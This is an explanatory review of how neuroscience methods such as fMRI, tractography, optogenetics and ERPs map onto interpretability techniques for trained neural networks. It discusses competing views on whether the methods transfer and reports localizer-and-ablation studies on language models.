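# Neuroscience methods applied to artificial neural networks: analogues of fMRI, tractography, optogenetics and event-related potentials

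## Four kinds of brain data and what a trained network makes available

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers set by training, often billions of them, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Its developers can measure how well it performs, but they cannot tell from the numbers alone why it gives a particular answer. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain networks by studying their internal workings. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that interpretability and neuroscience share the challenge of working out how activity spread over many small parts produces complex behaviour. Some researchers now apply versions of neuroscience techniques to trained networks.

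Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) maps activity across the whole brain, diffusion tractography estimates the paths of connections, optogenetics switches chosen cells on or off, and event-related potentials (ERPs) show the timing of responses.

### What the brain techniques measure

An fMRI scanner detects changes in blood. When neurons in an area become active, nearby vessels deliver extra oxygenated blood. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries the oxygen, behaves differently in a magnetic field when it has oxygen attached, so the scanner's signal rises where fresh blood arrives. Arslan's *Connectivity-Driven Parcellation Methods for the Human Cerebral Cortex* (2017) therefore calls the signal an indirect measure of neural activity. The signal also lags the activity, typically peaking five to six seconds later in humans, according to *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain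 activity* (Meyer-Baese, Watters and Keilholz, 2022). The same paper says that a voxel, the small cube of tissue that yields one number, is usually 3 to 4 mm across in common scanners and 0.4 to 0.5 mm in the strongest ones. Arslan gives a figure of 20 billion neurons for the human cortex, which has a volume of roughly half a litre, so each cubic millimetre contains about 40,000 neurons. A 3 mm voxel therefore combines the activity of about a million neurons, and a 0.5 mm voxel about 5,000.

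Experimenters can use these scans to compare activity between conditions, such as when a person looks at faces and when the same person looks at objects. They can also scan a person at rest and look for regions whose signals rise and fall together.

Diffusion tractography is based on the random motion of water. Over a time T, molecules with diffusion coefficient D cover a mean squared distance of 2DT along any one direction. For free water at body temperature, D is about 0.003 mm² per second, so in 50 milliseconds a molecule typically moves √(2 × 0.003 × 0.05) mm, or about 17 micrometres, which is the scale of cells. *40 Years of diffusion MRI in the brain* (Le Bihan, 2026) attributes the method's power to this scale, because the signal depends on obstacles much smaller than the millimetres-wide voxels that contain them. In white matter, where long nerve fibres (axons) run in bundles, water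 moves more easily along a bundle than across it. The scanner measures movement in at least six directions, and software fits a 3 × 3 matrix, the diffusion tensor, to each voxel. The tensor's longest axis is the estimated fibre direction.

A tracking program then starts at a seed voxel and steps along the estimated direction until a stopping rule ends the line. Probabilistic versions draw the direction at each step from a distribution and repeat the trace many times. The share of traces that reach a region gives a rough measure of confidence in the connection. Le Bihan calls the method "inferential, not photographic". *The Emerging Role of Tractography in Deep Brain Stimulation* reports that a typical 2 mm voxel holds around 100,000 axons. Where bundles cross inside a voxel, a single direction describes none of them properly. The same review estimates that this affects up to a third of white-matter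 voxels, while Arslan gives a figure of up to 90%. The finished map shows probable routes and contains no timing information.

In optogenetics, the experimenter changes neural activity instead of only recording it. *Genetic manipulation technologies for precise cellular control* dates the technique to 2005, when Boyden and colleagues showed that an algal protein, channelrhodopsin-2, could excite mammalian neurons under blue light with millisecond precision. The protein forms a channel in the cell membrane. Light opens the channel, positive ions flow through and the neuron becomes more likely to fire. Other light-driven proteins silence the neuron by pumping chloride ions into the cell or protons out of it. Experimenters usually inject a virus that carries the protein's gene, wait about three weeks and deliver the light through an implanted optical fibre, as *Recent advances in neural mechanism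 of general anesthesia induced unconsciousness* describes. Genetic targeting makes the method selective, because only neurons of one type, or only those that project to a certain place, make the protein. *Light Up the Brain* emphasises that the experimenter can switch such a group on and off reversibly. Experimenters usually target a class of cells within reach of the light rather than one chosen neuron.

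ERPs come from electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of voltages through electrodes on the scalp. An ERP is the part of the voltage that follows a particular event, such as a tone or a picture, at a consistent delay. *Event-related potential* attributes it to thousands or millions of similarly oriented cortical neurons acting in synchrony. *Biomarkers and neuromodulation techniques in substance use disorders* puts the deflections at a few microvolts, lasting tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Ongoing brain activity easily hides them, so experimenters recover them by averaging over many trials. If trial i records xᵢ(t) = s(t) + nᵢ(t), where s is the response at time t after the event and nᵢ is everything else, the average over N trials is s(t) plus the average of the noise. When the noise is independent from trial to trial, averaging shrinks its typical size by a factor of √N. Averaging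 100 trials reduces a background of 20 microvolts to 2, so a response of 5 microvolts stands out.

*Brain responses vary in duration* gives the classic example, the "oddball" experiment, in which a person responds to a rare target among frequent distractors. After averaging, the brain responses to targets and distractors differ at around 350 milliseconds, in a positive wave that researchers call the P300. EEG has fine timing but coarse spatial resolution, which Meyer-Baese and colleagues put at 10 to 20 mm.

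### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design that builds on an older and simpler kind of layer. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, write that layer as

r⁽ˡ⁾ = f(W⁽ˡ⁾ r⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾).

Here r⁽ˡ⁾ lists the activations of layer l, one number for each unit, or artificial neuron. The matrix W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the weights, where Wᵢⱼ sets how strongly unit j in the previous layer affects unit i. The vector b shifts each unit's baseline, and f is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them step by step to reduce the network's error. After training they normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

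A transformer for text first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a learned vector. This vector begins the residual stream at that token's position: a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. A typical layer makes two additions,

x ← x + attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x),

usually after rescaling x before each step.

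Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To compute the output at position t, the head takes the dot product of t's query with the key at each position s, then scales and normalises the results into positive numbers aₜₛ that sum to one. It then adds up the values in those proportions, Σₛ aₜₛvₛ, and another matrix maps the sum back into the residual stream. In a model that generates text, s covers only t itself and earlier positions. The numbers aₜₛ are usually called "attention weights", but the network computes them afresh for each input, so they behave like activations. In this report, "weight" means only a learned, fixed number.

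The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the stream's vector into a larger set of units, applies f, and projects the result back. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the network converts those scores into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019 and tiny by present standards, has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers. Each layer has 3,072 MLP units, for a total of 36,864.

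MLP units are the closest counterpart to neurons, but they have no location. Swapping two units in the same MLP, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so no natural neighbourhood of units corresponds to a voxel. Timing in milliseconds also doesn't matter to a transformer's computation. Its events follow an order through the layers and along the tokens.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

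A single unit in a trained network often responds to more than one thing. In an image classifier, for example, a unit can respond both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Interpretability researchers call this polysemanticity, and He and colleagues compare it with what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity, which Yang and Wang describe as common in the prefrontal cortex.

A common explanation is that the network represents more things than it has units. For example, two units can represent three features, where a feature is a direction in activation space that stands for something recognisable. The directions can be placed 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). All three features then change the first unit's value, so that unit is hard to interpret on its own. But if only one feature is present, at strength 1, measuring along its own direction gives 1 and measuring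 along either of the others gives −½, which becomes zero after a function that removes negative values. The code works as long as features rarely occur together, because when two do, each measures ½ instead of 1. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of nearly independent directions.

A sparse autoencoder is a small added network that tries to recover such directions. It takes an activation vector x and computes

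z = f(Wₑx + bₑ), followed by x̂ = W_d z + b_d.

The vector z has many more entries than x, and the columns of W_d form a dictionary of candidate features. In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|zₖ|. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of x, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then inspect the inputs that most activate each entry of z and try to name what those inputs have in common. One often-cited feature corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

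He and colleagues point out that the procedure is the opposite of much of neuroscience, where analysts usually assume fewer underlying factors than neurons. A program reads a unit's activation directly, but a dictionary of features is an estimate that depends on the training data, the size of the dictionary and the value of λ, and it generally leaves part of x unexplained.

### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

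"Connection" has several meanings in brain science. In *Edges in Brain Networks*, Faskowitz, Betzel and Sporns (2021) distinguish between physical links, statistical similarity and causal influence.

Structural connectivity is the physical wiring between parts of the brain, seen as synapses under a microscope or estimated as fibre bundles by tractography. In an artificial network, it is the architecture and weights. Functional connectivity is the statistical correlation between the activity of two parts, typically the Pearson correlation of two fMRI signals over time. An artificial network produces no signal at rest, so the researcher has to choose a set of inputs and correlate activations across them, and the result depends on that choice. Effective connectivity is the causal influence of one part on another in a given condition. Neuroscientists infer it from a statistical model or from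 the results of perturbing the brain. In an artificial network, a researcher can change one activation and measure the effect on another.

These do not always match. Two units in the same MLP have no weight between them, but they will correlate strongly if both respond to the same feature in the residual stream. Faskowitz and colleagues warn more generally that correlation mixes direct and indirect sources. Conversely, a large weight Wᵢⱼ contributes nothing to unit i on an input where unit j is at zero, because the contribution is the product Wᵢⱼrⱼ.

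### What a researcher can get from a network

Researchers can record every activation in a single run of a network, directly and at full precision, rather than inferring activity from blood flow or scalp voltage. Storing the activations becomes difficult for large models, but all of them are accessible in principle.

A network's weights are also fully accessible. Arslan judges a neuron-by-neuron map of the human brain infeasible with 2017 technology because the brain has trillions of synapses. A network's weight file is already such a map, but a complete map does not guarantee understanding. He and colleagues note that biologists mapped all the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans* and still could not derive its behaviour from the map alone. Researchers disagree about how much full access changes which methods are needed to study a network.

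Researchers can also repeat a trial on a network exactly, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware, because the same input and weights give the same activations. They can't do this with a brain, which never returns to precisely the same state. When a chatbot answers the same question in two ways, the variation usually comes from a random draw among the next-token probabilities, which researchers can make repeatable.

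Researchers can also intervene on a network. They can remove a part's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average (ablation), replace its activation with the value from another input (activation patching), or add a chosen direction to the residual stream (steering). The original network remains intact afterwards, and an altered copy can run beside it on the same text. Researchers can just as easily build an untrained comparison network with the same architecture and random weights.

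All of this requires having the model's weights. People who can use a commercial model only through its interface see just the input and output text, sometimes with a few token probabilities, so they cannot use most of the procedures below.

| Technique | What the brain version measures | Nearest network procedure | Difficulty that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Blood oxygenation in voxels about 0.4 to 4 mm wide, over seconds | Record all activations on chosen inputs, then compare them between tasks or correlate them | The delayed, indirect signal and the forced pooling of thousands of neurons |
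| Diffusion tractography | Water movement in voxels of about 2 mm, from which software infers fibre routes | Read the weights and trace contributions from one part to the next | Uncertainty about which physical connections exist |
| Optogenetics | The effect of exciting or silencing a chosen class of cells, with millisecond control | Ablate or patch chosen units, or steer along a chosen direction | Gene delivery, surgery and the limited reach of the light |
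| ERPs | Scalp voltage averaged around an event, in milliseconds, located to within 10 to 20 mm | Align activations on a chosen token or event and average over many inputs | Background noise between repeats of one stimulus, and the blending of sources at the scalp |

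## The main views on whether the methods transfer

Many neuroscience techniques were designed around the difficulty of recording from brains. Most of that difficulty disappears with a trained network, and researchers disagree about how many of the techniques are still worth using. Four positions recur in the literature, and they overlap somewhat. For example, Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, wrote the main statement of one and is a senior author of the main statement of another.

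### Shared problems and Marr's three levels

He and colleagues start from two difficulties that the fields share. A model with hundreds of billions of weights has too many dimensions to inspect one at a time, and nobody knows in advance whether to study single units, whole layers or directions in activation space. Neuroscientists have faced both problems for decades. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long review of how brain research could help make AI safer. Both fields study systems with millions or billions of parts that evolution or training shaped to perform well, regardless of whether anyone could understand them.

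He and colleagues sort the available tools by the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which Marr illustrated with a cash register. The computational level covers what the register does and why. The register adds prices, and addition is the right operation because it fits our idea of a fair bill, in which the total doesn't depend on the order of the items or on whether we ring them up together or in two batches. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and what steps it follows. It might hold prices as decimal digits, add the rightmost digits first and carry a one when their sum exceeds nine. The implementation level covers the parts that carry out those steps, such as toothed wheels in an old register and transistors in a newer one.

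A mechanic could describe every wheel in a cash register without noticing that the machine adds, and two registers can follow the same steps with different parts. He and colleagues therefore argue that a network needs explaining at all three levels, with different tools for each. For example, if a language model completes "37 + 48 =" correctly, testing it on thousands of other sums will show whether it adds or has only memorised common cases. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from activations, can show how the model represents 37 and 48 at each layer. Ablating attention heads and MLP units then shows which parts the calculation depends on.

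Mineault and colleagues match up the methods of the two fields. Connectomics, the mapping of all the connections in a nervous system, corresponds to tracing circuits through a network's weights. Sparse autoencoders resemble sparse coding, an older idea in neuroscience about how the brain represents images.

Their most detailed example comes from an image classifier. Researchers generated images that strongly activated particular units and looked at natural pictures that did the same. From these, they suspected that some of the units detected curves. They then showed the network artificial curves with different angles and bends, and plotted each unit's response. Neuroscientists call such plots tuning curves and have used them for decades to study the visual cortex. The plots revealed a family of units that responded most strongly to similar bends at different angles. The researchers then set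 the weights of a small circuit by hand and reproduced the main findings. This last step, which is far beyond what anyone can do in a visual cortex, is the strongest evidence in the example because a wrong account of the circuit would probably have produced a copy that didn't work.

In their review, Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that many neuroscience methods don't carry over. Many exist to produce estimates from noisy and partial recordings, which network researchers don't have. Others suit recurrent systems, whose activity feeds back into itself over time, and transformers have no close equivalent. Neurons with similar preferences also tend to be near each other in the brain, but this doesn't help with network units, which have no location. The researchers accept that interpretability research may already have absorbed most of the useful ideas, and they recommend trying those it has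 seldom used, such as methods from connectomics and the study of dynamical systems. The shared-problem argument therefore supports borrowing neuroscience's questions more than its procedures, some of which, such as correcting for the delay in blood flow, have no use in a network.

### Exploiting direct access

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes his co-founder Chris Olah as one of the first people to attempt a systematic study of the insides of networks. Olah begins his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) by admitting that he knows little about neuroscience and is surprised by how much easier his job is than a neuroscientist's. Brilliant people have studied the brain for decades and have only begun to understand it. Olah lists six advantages that interpretability researchers have, and argues that they should exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible"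 if they are to make faster progress.

Two advantages of studying artificial networks rather than brains are complete recordings of their activity and access to all their weights. Olah points out that even a full map of a brain's connections would not show whether each connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly.

Another advantage is that many networks reuse the same weights. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, apply copies of each unit, with identical weights, to different places in the picture, so understanding one copy is enough to understand them all. Olah estimates that this often cuts the number of distinct units in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. He compares about 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex, with about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. A small team can study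 1,000 units one by one. Transformers also reuse weights, applying the same ones at every token position, but the tens of thousands of MLP units in GPT-2 small are all distinct. This advantage is therefore much weaker for language models than for the convolutional networks Olah discusses.

Olah also thinks that networks make it easier to separate correlation from cause. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs might detect a whole head, an ear, a patch of fur or something that merely tends to appear near dogs. A technique called feature visualisation starts from random noise and changes the image bit by bit to raise the unit's activation. If x is the image and a(x) is the activation, each step is

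x ← x + η∇a(x),

where the gradient ∇a(x) is the direction of change that raises a fastest and η is a small step size. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so an image that contains only an eye suggests that the unit detects eyes. Olah adds a caveat: researchers usually impose extra constraints on the image, and these also influence the result. Text is less convenient for this method, because no token lies halfway between two others.

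The remaining advantages are control and permanence. A researcher can set units to any value and edit single weights. Everyone can keep studying the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas a neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it and can't hand it to another laboratory. Olah also mentions that his work involves no animal suffering, although he thinks it's worth asking whether networks might one day deserve moral consideration.

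These advantages suit a way of working that Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, the machine-readable version, without the programmer's source code. The weights correspond to the compiled program, and the architecture to the machine that runs it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already claimed that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in the weights by studying the connections.

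Work by other groups gives this some support. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained to judge relative depth from pairs of stereo images, which requires working out which points in the two images belong to the same object. They traced the size and sign of the trained weights and found that the network relied mainly on negative weights, which suppressed false matches. This was surprising because an obvious strategy is to use positive weights to detect matches. Studying the wiring therefore produced a short explanation of how the network works, although the network had only one narrow task.

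Olah doesn't claim that neuroscience has nothing to offer. He gave a keynote at Cosyne 2026, a large computational neuroscience conference, and asked the organisers not to post it online. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's blog post, reports that he repeatedly asked the audience for help with understanding language models. The attendee recalls him arguing that brains and language models both have neurons, and that anyone who fails to understand language models, the easier system, will probably fail with the brain too. The attendee accepted both points but thought they didn't suit the audience, since many of the researchers who care most about intelligent systems have left for AI, and those who stayed tend to care about animals and brains.

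### Networks as a test of the tools

A researcher with access to every activation and weight in a network can still arrive at an appealing but wrong explanation. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) worries that neuroscientists' own methods can mislead them in the same way. Neuroscientists check that a tool is mathematically sound and publish when it gives an interesting result, but they seldom check whether it leads to a correct understanding of the system, and analyses that led nowhere tend to go unreported. Lindsay writes that complicated systems are "easy to find stories in", and that different analyses of the same recordings can yield different stories. She also cites the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that misunderstanding something often feels as good as understanding it.

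Artificial networks let researchers test the explanations that an analysis suggests. If a layer seems to keep two kinds of information separate, a researcher can disturb one kind and check whether the other survives, an experiment that is often infeasible in a brain. Lindsay wants researchers to judge each tool by how close it brings them to a prediction that such an experiment confirms. Because researchers have full access to a network, they also can't attribute a puzzling result to an unrecorded area or a change in the animal's state, as they could with a brain, and have to admit that the analysis fell short.

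Researchers usually test a tool on artificial data with a known answer. Lindsay thinks it is an advantage that nobody understands neural networks, because people who know the answer can steer an analysis towards it without noticing. Hand-made test data also tend to contain simple mechanisms, so they favour tools that find simple mechanisms. She prefers networks to the simulated microprocessor on which Jonas and Kording tried out neuroscience methods in 2017, because networks share more of the brain's basic properties.

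Lindsay's proposal doesn't require networks to work like brains, only that their data satisfy a tool's assumptions. The tool should then be able to reveal both similarities and differences, as it would for two species performing the same task. For some tools, network data don't meet this requirement. For example, neuroscientists study noise correlations, which are fluctuations that neurons share from one trial to the next. Most networks have no such fluctuations. A researcher could add some, but the findings would then depend heavily on how the researcher added them. Lindsay expects similar trouble with brain rhythms.

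For decades, neuroscientists took a neuron's strong preference for one kind of stimulus as a sign that it mattered for processing that stimulus. Studies of artificial networks have cast doubt on this. Lindsay cites several in which such preferences mattered much less to performance than the neuroscience literature would suggest, and were sometimes associated with worse performance. She also cites work on recurrent networks in which a popular method for comparing the geometry of two systems' responses picked up differences unrelated to their function. Her main interest is in what these results mean for brain research, but they matter more directly to interpretability researchers, because the tools misled on the kind of system these researchers want to understand.

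Lindsay's two roles are compatible. Researchers might try a method on a network because the fields share problems, and then treat a confirmed prediction as evidence for what they find.

### Learning rules instead of trained weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that trained networks have the kind of explanation the other researchers want. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn what those lines do and why. After training, the network has millions of weights. Specialists can inspect each one, but Lillicrap and Kording say that neither they nor anyone they know can explain how the network tells a cat from a dog.

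Lillicrap and Kording hold that, at least so far, people have meaningfully understood a system only when they had a compact description of it. On this view, understanding a trained network depends on how far it can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough for a player never to lose. Nobody has found anything similar for Go. Counting only reasonably likely games, with 800 moves and 100 options at each, Lillicrap and Kording get 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰. A fact that rules out half of them leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹, and it would take about 5,300 such facts to narrow them down to a single game. Instructional books on Go help people play better, but beyond the big rules there are many small ones that together still matter a great deal.

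Image recognition has the same difficulty. Lillicrap and Kording report that engineers can't readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people can't understand even the compressed versions. They attribute this to the world itself, which contains many facts that can't be derived from a general principle. An adult knows, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. A system that uses thousands of such facts has to store them, and any description complete enough to reproduce the system's full behaviour has to include them too.

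Some neuroscientists hope to describe the brain at a middle level, much as physicists use temperature and pressure to predict what a gas will do without tracking its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording reply that this works for a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose the effects of their past. A brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Units in a trained network aren't interchangeable either, since each has its own learned weights.

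They recommend instead studying the architecture, the learning rule, and the loss function, which is the measure of error that training reduces. When researchers find a certain representation in a network, they can ask which of these would have produced it. They can also use this knowledge to build a network for a new task, whereas the weights of an image classifier alone are useful for little besides classifying the same sorts of images.

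Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, which they say must be far easier than understanding a brain. They don't claim to have proved that this is impossible, but they suggest looking for such a proof. They also mention that some future AI might understand what people can't.

Lindsay agrees that nothing guarantees a satisfying description, but she thinks it reasonable to expect one that is shorter than a list of all the weights and activations. If researchers try hard and fail to find one, neuroscientists should want to know, because nobody has explained why brains would be any easier. The two sides can both be right, because a much shorter description could still be unreadable. AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, has about 60 million weights, so a description 600 times shorter would still contain 100,000 numbers.

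The compression argument is also about a network's entire behaviour, and most practical questions are narrower. A developer who wants to know why a model refuses a harmless request doesn't need an account of everything the model knows. The stereo network shows that a single ability can have a short explanation, and Mineault and colleagues list partial circuits that researchers have since found in language models, including ones for addition and for recalling facts. The training recipe also can't answer every question about a finished model. If two models come from the same code but different data, researchers have to examine the models or their behaviour to find out where they differ.

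### Where the views part

Thompson argues in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that much of the controversy over networks as models of the brain is about what counts as progress, which depends on the goal. Goals differ in the debate over transferring methods too. Olah looks for algorithms in the weights, Lindsay for hypotheses that survive an experiment, and Lillicrap and Kording for a description compact enough to communicate and complete enough to work. But there are also narrower disagreements about the four brain techniques that evidence can help settle.

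One question is what a summary adds when a full recording is available. Recording only the MLP units of GPT-2 small over a million tokens produces about 37 billion numbers, so researchers have to summarise somehow. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a case where a summary loses very little, a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. If r lists the neurons' activity, then r = Uz, where z holds six numbers and U is a fixed 5,000 × 6 matrix. Anyone who knows U and can record six suitable neurons without noise can work out the activity of the other 4,994. Mineault and colleagues make a related point about fMRI. Random mixtures of many neurons roughly preserve the distances between the responses to different stimuli, so researchers can still learn something from coarse measurements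 about how a brain arranges what it represents. A plain average is riskier because opposite changes cancel out. If one unit rises by 1 and its neighbour falls by 1, the average stays the same, and in an artificial network the researcher decides which units count as neighbours.

Olah and his colleagues are more confident than Lillicrap and Kording that wiring reveals function. The stereo network supports Olah's view, but nobody can explain the large classifiers, which supports Lillicrap and Kording's scepticism. Much of the difference between these cases is probably due to the size of the network and the breadth of its task. Transformers complicate the question because attention depends on the input, so a route that carries information on one sentence may carry none on the next.

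Everyone agrees that researchers can easily intervene on networks, but it is less clear what an intervention proves. Suppose two units carry the same signal and the next layer takes the larger of the two values. Ablating either unit changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, yet ablating both destroys the signal. Mineault and colleagues report that this kind of redundancy has frustrated attempts to remove unwanted behaviour from language models by ablating the units involved. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording included removing units among the methods that they thought had not produced a good understanding of any large network. Lindsay gives interventions more weight, but only when a hypothesis predicted the result beforehand.

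Brains and artificial networks differ most in timing. Lindsay notes that networks without feedback have no built-in dynamics, so a transformer has only the order of its layers and tokens in place of milliseconds. Researchers have to show in each case whether a peak at layer 8 means anything like an ERP's peak at 350 milliseconds.

Finally, artefacts can be hard to tell from findings. Repeating a measurement helps in neuroscience because the noise changes each time, but a network given the same input will repeat a misleading result exactly. Laboratories that study different animals find out, almost by accident, whether a result holds beyond one brain, whereas a community that studies Olah's shared network, a single copy of InceptionV1, could spend years on a quirk of that copy. Researchers can guard against this by retraining the network from different random starting weights and checking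 whether the result recurs. They can also examine an untrained copy, since a pattern that appears there too can't be something the network learned.

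## fMRI-like scans that compare activity between tasks

Neuroscientists usually interpret fMRI signals by comparing conditions, because every part of a living brain is always active. For example, a person in the scanner reads sentences and then strings of made-up words, and the analyst looks for voxels that respond more to the sentences. The benefit of such a comparison is less obvious in a trained network, where researchers can record every unit exactly and switch any of them off, but it can at least narrow down which units to study. A mid-sized language model has over 100,000 units at the outputs of its layers, and comparing their activity on two sets of inputs can reduce these to about a thousand candidates. Researchers disagree about whether the model depends on those candidates more than on other units.

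### How a functional localizer works

A functional localizer is a comparison that defines a region by its responses instead of its anatomy. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the standard localizer for the human language areas, with few changes, to 18 language models.

They used the same stimuli as the brain experiments: 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They ran each one through the model and recorded the residual stream vector at the last token after every layer, counting each coordinate as one unit. Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer, therefore has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units, each with 240 values for sentences and 240 for non-words.

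The next step is a separate Welch's t-test for each unit:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂).

m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activations on sentences and non-words, v₁ and v₂ are the variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stimuli. Suppose a unit averages 1.2 on 240 sentences and 0.9 on 240 non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both. The denominator is √(0.25/240 + 0.25/240), or about 0.046, so t is about 6.6. A unit with the same averages but a standard deviation of 3 has a t of only 1.1, because the difference is small compared with the unit's variation.

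The researchers then rank all the units by t and keep the top 1%, which is 1,310 units in this example. They set those units to zero, test the model, and compare the result with that of zeroing 1,310 units drawn at random from the rest. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has exactly these dimensions, averaged 77.1% on three sets of language tests when intact, 55.9% without the selected units, and 76.1% without random ones.

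The ablation is essential because the ranking returns 1,310 units regardless of how the model works. It would still return that many if a researcher shuffled the stimulus labels, making the distinction between the two sets meaningless.

### The language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the ablation on ten models and found the same pattern in all of them. Zeroing the top 0.125% of units had an effect of d = 0.8, where d is the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread. For random units, d was 0.1. The effect varied a lot between models. Ablating 46 units lowered Gemma-2B's score by 24 points, whereas ablating 163 units lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by less than 2 points.

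The selected units also responded as expected to new material. They responded most to sentences, least to scrambled non-words, and at levels in between to scrambled real words and grammatical sentences built from invented words. They also responded more strongly to ordinary sentences than to arithmetic or computer code.

The ablation shows that the models depend on these units, but not that they depend on them for language in particular. Afterwards, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", and Gemma-2B fell from 81% to 52% on BLiMP, a grammar test in which guessing gives 50%. A model in that state would probably fail any test. People with damage to the language areas can often still do arithmetic, which is part of the evidence that those areas are specialised for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show the same separation in a language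 model, because a model that can't understand its input can't attempt an arithmetic problem.

They also tried two other localizers from neuroscience. One compares hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to pick out the brain's multiple demand network, regions that respond to many kinds of mental effort. The other compares stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map to pick out regions involved in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Both sets of stories require the same kind of logic, since both describe something that no longer matches the world, but only the first involves a mind.

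These localizers gave mixed results, with selective damage in three of the ten models for arithmetic and four for theory of mind. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on false-belief questions from 81% to 65%, while ablating random units lowered it only to 77%, as expected if the theory-of-mind units are specialised. But in Phi-3.5-mini, both ablations lowered accuracy from 51% to 18%. In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy from 82% to 77%, while ablating random units lowered it to 47%.

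### Failures on social and mathematical tasks

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed up on the mixed results in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, testing 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They used the same two localizers and zeroed the top 1% of units. For comparison, they also zeroed the bottom 1% and 15 random selections per model. They tested the models on three sets of false-belief questions and three sets of mathematical or visual reasoning questions.

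Ablating the top units didn't reduce accuracy significantly more than the controls did on any of the six sets. On MATH, a set of 4,914 mathematics questions, ablating the bottom units reduced accuracy significantly more than ablating the top or random units. Ablating the units selected with the arithmetic localizer also hurt performance on all three false-belief tests more than ablating the theory-of-mind units did.

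Jamaa and colleagues rank units by signed t, so the bottom units have the most negative t and respond much more to the control stimuli. Units that ignore the contrast have a t near zero and sit in the middle. This may explain why the bottom units matter, which surprised Jamaa and colleagues, who describe them as the least active.

The sign of t is also arbitrary for a coordinate of the residual stream. In a model that uses RMS normalisation, as the Llama and Qwen models do, someone could reverse the sign of one coordinate wherever a layer writes to it and reverse the weights that read it. The model would compute the same function, but that coordinate's t would change from, for example, +9 to −9, and the unit would move from the top of the list to the bottom. Damage from disabling the bottom units is therefore weak evidence against the localizer. There is stronger evidence in the findings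 that disabling the top units did no more damage than disabling random ones, and that the arithmetic localizer did more harm to theory of mind than the theory-of-mind localizer did.

### Outlier units

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) question even the language result. Earlier studies had found that a few units in a language model have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Storing these units' values less precisely can ruin the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method based on differences in activation is likely to select these units because their values are so large, and that setting them to zero then breaks the model for reasons unrelated to language.

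The random control doesn't rule this out. If three of the 4,096 coordinates are outliers in all 32 layers, then 96 of the 131,072 units are outliers. A random draw of 163 units misses all 96 about 89% of the time, and a draw of 1,310 misses them 38% of the time. Random ablations would then often look harmless even if the model depended heavily on a few outliers. A result from AlKhamissi and colleagues is consistent with this. Gemma-2B averaged 69% after they zeroed a random 0.5% of its units, but 60% after they zeroed a random 1%. Since they drew those units from outside the language set, some units that the localizer didn't select must be very important to the model.

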